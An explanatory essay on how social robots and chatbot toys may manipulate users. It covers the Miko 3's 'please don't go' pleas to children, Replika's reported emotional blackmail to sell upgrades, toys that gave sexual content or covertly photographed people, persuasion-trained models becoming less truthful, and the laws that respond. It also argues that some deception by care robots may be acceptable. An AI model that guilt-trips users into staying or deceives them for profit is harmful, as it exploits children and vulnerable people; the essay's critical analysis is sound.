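Manipulating someone means influencing them by exploiting a weakness in their judgement or feelings, such as guilt, loneliness or a fear of seeming rude, instead of giving them reasons to weigh. One rough test is whether the influence would still work if the person understood it. Someone who learns why a robot recommends the stairs may still think climbing them is a good idea. But suppose a robot sighs whenever its owner puts it away, because its makers found that sighing keeps people subscribed. An owner who felt guilty when the robot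 sighed would probably stop feeling guilty after learning this.

A robot can manipulate someone without saying anything false. It could truthfully remind a lonely man that nobody else has spoken to him all day, then offer him a longer conversation for a fee. Some deception, on the other hand, isn't manipulative. For example, a feint in a game doesn't take unfair advantage of people who have agreed to play.

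The boundary between manipulation and persuasion is less clear. Vonschallen and colleagues define persuasion as creating or changing emotions, thoughts or behaviour, which is broad enough to include manipulation. A narrower definition requires that people remain free to refuse, but manipulation usually leaves them free to do so while making refusal feel worse than it should.

Babel and colleagues argue that humanlike design can itself be a "dark pattern", a term from web design for features that exploit people's biases to push them into doing things they don't want to do. The bias here is the tendency to see human qualities in machines. They cite Marchegiani's argument that false beliefs of this kind lead people to apply the wrong social rules, sometimes even when they know they are talking to a chatbot. For example, someone may feel that they can't walk away from a robot while it is speaking.

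A robot in everyday use is most likely to manipulate people through an effect found in the laboratory if four conditions hold: its owner or maker wants something that the user doesn't, it has a role that people trust, the user meets it repeatedly, and nobody tells the user what its behaviour is for. Manipulation doesn't require all four, since a stranger can manipulate someone in a minute, but each condition makes the influence more harmful or harder to resist.

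### A robot that objects when a child leaves

Some toys now on sale make pleas like that of Horstmann's Nao robot, which begged people not to switch it off. Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) bought four toys with built-in chatbots for *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a report by the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund. One couldn't stay connected to the internet long enough to be tested. When testers told the other three they had to go, two sometimes discouraged them from leaving.

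One of the toys was the Miko 3, a small wheeled robot with a face on a screen that its makers market for children aged five to ten. Education Week's *'Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies'* (2026) reports that Senator Marsha Blackburn brought a Miko to a Senate hearing in January 2026 and objected that such toys tell children "please don't go!" and "take me with you". The table compares the two robots on the four conditions.

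| Condition | Nao in the laboratory | Miko 3 at home |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains if the user stays | The researchers got their data either way | The company sells a subscription for $14.99 a month |
| Trusted role | Partner in a short planning task | "Best buddy", from the moment a child opens the box |
| Repeated contact | One session | Potentially every day |
| Hidden purpose | Researchers had no lasting reason to hide it | A young child is unlikely to guess it |

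The subscription pays for extra games, videos and branded content, so the company has a reason to keep children playing. It also has a reason not to alarm the parents, who pay the subscription, but that may be a weak restraint if they rarely hear the conversations.

Small children tend to trust talking machines. The *AI Toys Advisory* (2025) from Fairplay, a group that campaigns against marketing to children, cites research in which 75% of children aged three to ten believed that Amazon's Alexa always tells the truth.

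Repeated contact could make the plea more or less effective. A child who leaves anyway and finds the toy cheerful the next morning may learn that "please don't go" means nothing, much as players learned to see through Dragan's exaggerated feint. But the players had no affection for a dot on a screen. A child who grows fond of the toy may find the plea harder to ignore each time.

Telling a child that Miko is a robot doesn't help much, because the child may already know. It would help more to explain that the toy isn't sad and that a company benefits when the conversation goes on.

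The four conditions therefore fit this toy quite well, but the case against it still lacks evidence that anybody designed the pleas. A language model can produce them because people write that way about friends, and Murray and colleagues found that the toys didn't always give the same answer to the same question. Even so, a company that learns about this behaviour and keeps it because it is profitable is responsible for the consequences. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) reports that in PIRG's 2026 tests, the Miko 3 was less likely to protest when a conversation ended, and its chatbot could be disabled entirely. The improvement suggests that makers can reduce this behaviour when they want to.

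Evidence of an effect on children is also missing. PIRG's researchers said the goodbyes in these tests themselves, so the results show what the toys did, but not whether it would keep a child playing. In a simple experiment, researchers could give two groups of children the same toy, turn off the pleas for one group, and record how long the children kept playing after they first tried to stop.

A robot that urges its user to buy something would meet the first condition more clearly. The best-documented example is Replika, a companion chatbot without a body. Babel and colleagues cite reports that it used emotional blackmail to keep people talking and to get them to pay for upgrades and exclusive interactions. A robot could run the same software, but people wouldn't necessarily spend more than they do with the chatbot.

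### What testers have found in talking toys

PIRG tested seven toys for its 2026 report. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) describes the worst failures. A stuffed panda from GoLabs and a plastic bunny from Alilo gave sexually explicit answers and told the researchers where to find dangerous objects. Their safety filters became less reliable as conversations went on. FoloToy's teddy bear Kumma, which had failed badly in 2025, now cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones.

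These are serious faults, but they aren't manipulation. A toy that explains how to light a match puts a child at risk without trying to get anything out of them. However, a company that can't stop its toy from talking about sex probably can't guarantee that the toy will never manipulate a child through guilt.

Curio's Grok, a stuffed rocket, and Ropet's Kamomo, a robotic pet, listened to nearby conversations whenever they were on. The Kamomo also unexpectedly photographed a researcher, including in a "Minor Mode" that Ropet claims prevents new photos. It would have photographed a family in the same way, whether by design or because of a software fault. If it was not a fault, the photography looks like what Danaher calls hidden state deception.

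Common Sense Media's *AI Toys* (2026) describes tests of three toys, Grem, Bondu and the Miko 3, with accounts set to ages six to 13. The organisation, which reviews media for families, rated the overall risk "unacceptable" and found that all three toys had design features that create emotional attachment. Miko disputes this sort of criticism. It told Giella that its robot does better than leading general-purpose models on Miko's own child-safety benchmarks, and that PIRG's 2026 report named it the platform with the most consistent safeguards.

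Some of the advertising is more worrying than the conversations. In a November 2026 letter, more than 155 groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling chatbot toys for children. Daily Voice reports that they had found over 50 on Amazon's American site. Some listings advertised toys that could copy a family member's voice. A toy that speaks in a mother's voice would have far more authority than Aroyo's android double of a professor did, and a child would be far more trusting than the people who heard the android. The letter documents the advertisements but no case in which a toy used a parent's voice to influence a child.

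Fairplay says Amazon has since removed toys from at least eight brands, including Miko, Curio and Ropet, but missed a few. Amazon left AI companions for adults on sale.

The long-term harms are feared but not yet documented. Fairplay suggests that children who become attached to a toy that calls itself a "friendly, trustworthy buddy" may be easier to manipulate later. Education Week quotes a researcher, Robb, who worries that children won't learn to disagree and make up from a companion that never says no. Both predictions are plausible, but testing them would require following children for years, and Murray and colleagues say it is too early for such studies. They also mention possible benefits, citing a study in which talking with a chatbot improved primary-school pupils' results in English as a foreign language, but they think education needs more specialised systems than those in the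 toys.

### Older people, shops, patrols and smiling faces

There is much less evidence about robots for other users. An older person who lives alone with a companion robot may meet the conditions for manipulation even better than a child does, since the robot can be a friend, a nurse and a source of reminders all day. A company could most easily exploit people like the few participants who stayed strongly attached to the emotional Pepper robot in van Maris's study. A subscription increases this risk because these people are also the least likely to cancel.

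Shop robots meet the first condition but not the others. Customers know the shop wants to sell them things, and most encounters are short. Humanlike service robots also seemed less sincere when they tried to persuade people, so shoppers have some protection. That protection would be weaker if the robot had first spent months as a helpful guide in the same neighbourhood, or if the customer took it home.

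Patrol robots raise a different problem because they can give orders, as the robot guard in Agrawal and Williams's field experiment did when it sent people to another exit. Such an order would be manipulative if the robot exploited a false belief to make people comply, such as the belief that it could arrest them. Simply looking official is closer to a false claim of authority, which a posted notice of the robot's actual powers would largely correct.

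Engineers are making robot faces more convincing. Columbia Engineering's *A robot named 'Emo' can out-smile you by 840 milliseconds* describes a robot head that anticipates people's expressions and mirrors them, where most machines could only react late. A smile feels shared when it coincides with one's own but can look like mockery when it is delayed. Emo is a research prototype, and nobody has shown that its smile gets people to buy or confide anything. Research with Pepper also suggests a drawback, since people lost trust faster in the expressive version when it behaved badly.

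### What text chatbots add to the picture

Far more people have taken part in persuasion trials with text chatbots than with robots. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Additional training for persuasion increased the models' persuasive effect by up to 51%, and instructions on how to argue increased it by up to 27%. Personalising the messages or using a larger model had smaller effects. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

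*Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) reports another large set of trials, in which chatbots argued for candidates before real elections. In the United States, a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. The change is small for one person, but a company or campaign can use chatbots to hold such conversations with millions of people.

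For robots, the results on training matter more than the size of the effect. A manufacturer can train a model to be more persuasive before putting it in a toy, without adding any gestures, and this training may make the model less truthful. Babel and colleagues also cite work by Danry and colleagues in which deceptive AI-written explanations were more persuasive than honest ones, both in getting people to believe false headlines and in making them doubt true ones.

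The evidence on whether personal information makes persuasion more effective is less consistent. Vonschallen and colleagues review several studies in which messages adapted to someone's personality or politics had more influence than general ones, but personalisation made only a modest difference in the British trials. The participants in those trials were strangers discussing politics for a few minutes. A household robot could learn when its owner is tired, who has stopped visiting and which compliments work, and no trial has tested the effect of such knowledge.

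Researchers have not yet tested whether a body makes a language model more persuasive, but there are reasons to expect some difference. Vonschallen and colleagues draw on the elaboration likelihood model, a standard psychological theory that distinguishes persuasion through careful thought about arguments from persuasion through surface cues, such as an attractive speaker. A robot's friendly face and well-timed smile are surface cues, and the theory predicts that their effects fade sooner than those of careful thought. A single-session study would therefore overstate how persuasive a body is. In a home, the fading may not matter because people would encounter the cues every day.

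### The rules in December 2026

Several laws now deal with humanlike or manipulative AI, though few of them were written with robots in mind.

| Rule | Main effect | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Bans harmful manipulative or deceptive techniques and the exploitation of vulnerable people | 2 February 2025 |
| China's interim measures on anthropomorphic AI | Regulate services that offer sustained emotional interaction | 15 July 2026 |
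| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Requires makers to ensure people know they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 867 | Bans toys with companion chatbots for under-16s, until 2031 | 1 January 2027 |
| New York S.9408A | Bans chatbot toys for children aged 12 and under, for five years | 22 February 2027 |

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to banning manipulation itself. It covers subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, and systems that exploit a person's age, disability or social or economic situation. It applies whether distorting people's behaviour is the system's objective or only its effect, so a regulator doesn't have to prove that a company intended harm.

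However, the ban applies only if significant harm results or is reasonably likely. A robot that talks an older man into one unnecessary subscription would probably not meet this threshold, but one that gradually empties his savings or cuts him off from his family might. Most of the behaviour that testers have documented in toys is closer to the subscription case, and a regulator would need the missing evidence about children to argue otherwise.

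Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires makers to design AI systems so that people know they are dealing with one, unless this is obvious. It usually is obvious with a wheeled robot, so this duty adds little. The article also requires those who use a system to recognise people's emotions to tell the people exposed to it. This could matter more, because it would cover a robot that watches for signs of loneliness. Neither duty requires makers or users to disclose why a robot is asking someone to stay.

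California's disclosure rule has the same limitation. According to GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), existing law requires operators of companion chatbots to give notice if a reasonable person would otherwise think the chatbot was human, and to tell users they know are minors that they are talking to AI. Few people would mistake the Miko 3 for a human, so an adult who owned one might never be entitled to a notice.

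SB 867 avoids the problem by banning products instead of requiring labels. It defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives adaptive, humanlike responses and can meet someone's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship across several conversations. The definition excludes bots used only for customer service, which would exempt most shop robots, and voice assistants that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke emotion. A maker might try to sell a toy that keeps no record of past conversations, and a court would have to decide whether it could still meet a child's social needs.

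Supporters of the California ban include the American Academy of Pediatrics in California, while the California Retailers Association opposed it, according to the state's Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. California also passed limits on chatbots in general. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that a second new law sets time limits for minors and requires operators to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. A time limit directly addresses machines that beg children to stay, because it applies whether or not anyone can prove that the begging was deliberate.

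New York Governor Kathy Hochul gave manipulation as one reason for the ban. *Five biggest toys banned for children in New York* (Giella, 2026) quotes her warning that chatbots disguised as toys could "manipulate" children's feelings, and reports penalties of up to $15,000 a day for each violation. Neither state's toy ban protects older people who have companion robots.

China's measures are broader. According to Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026), they apply to AI services for the public that simulate human personality, thinking and communication in continuous emotional interaction. This definition is based on what the service does, so it could cover a companion robot as well as an app. Providers may not generate content for minors that could trigger extreme emotional responses or encourage unsafe behaviour. According to the law firm Latham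 & Watkins, they must also submit a safety assessment to the provincial authorities before launch, and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 active users a month. This allows a regulator to look at a product before anyone complains about it. It is unclear how well this works, as the measures have been in force for less than five months.

### Whether care robots should be allowed to deceive

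An older British rule would have gone further than most of these laws. In 2010, experts convened by two research councils drew up five principles of robotics. The fourth is that robots are manufactured artefacts, that nobody should design them deceptively to exploit vulnerable users, and that their machine nature should be transparent. The principles had no legal force, and the wording leaves some doubt about whether the fourth also forbids deception that helps a vulnerable person.

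The case for letting robots deceive people is strongest in dementia care. A woman who asks every evening when her husband will be home may grieve again each time someone tells her that he is dead, and she won't remember the answer long enough to benefit from it. Human carers often change the subject or play along. It seems harsh to demand that a robot be more honest than a kind nurse. On average, readers of Rosero's story about such a lie approved of it.

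Babel and colleagues consider a more extreme case, in which a robot tells a suicidal person "I will miss you if you die". The robot won't miss anyone, but if the sentence keeps the person alive until help arrives, few people would object to it afterwards.

A company can also take a sentence its robot learned to say in an emergency, such as "I will miss you", and use it to try to stop a customer from cancelling a subscription or leaving at the end of a free trial. The benefits are also less certain than they look, because Winkle's exercise robot might have motivated people just as well without claiming to have feelings.

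People may also find out that a robot has deceived them. Babel and colleagues call one version of this the "Santa Claus AI" problem, in which someone has to decide when and how to tell a child that the friend who seemed to love being read to was not a person. Parents already do this with Santa Claus, but a robot is in the home, answers the child's questions and may come with a monthly fee.

These objections are weaker if the deception is specific and someone other than the company controls it. A person in the early stages of dementia could agree in advance that carers and robots may later go along with their false beliefs, or name a relative to decide. The relative would know exactly which false statements the robot was allowed to make, and the maker would earn nothing extra from them. This arrangement would permit the kind answer about the husband but would rule out a robot telling the same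 woman that it would be lonely if her family switched to a cheaper model.
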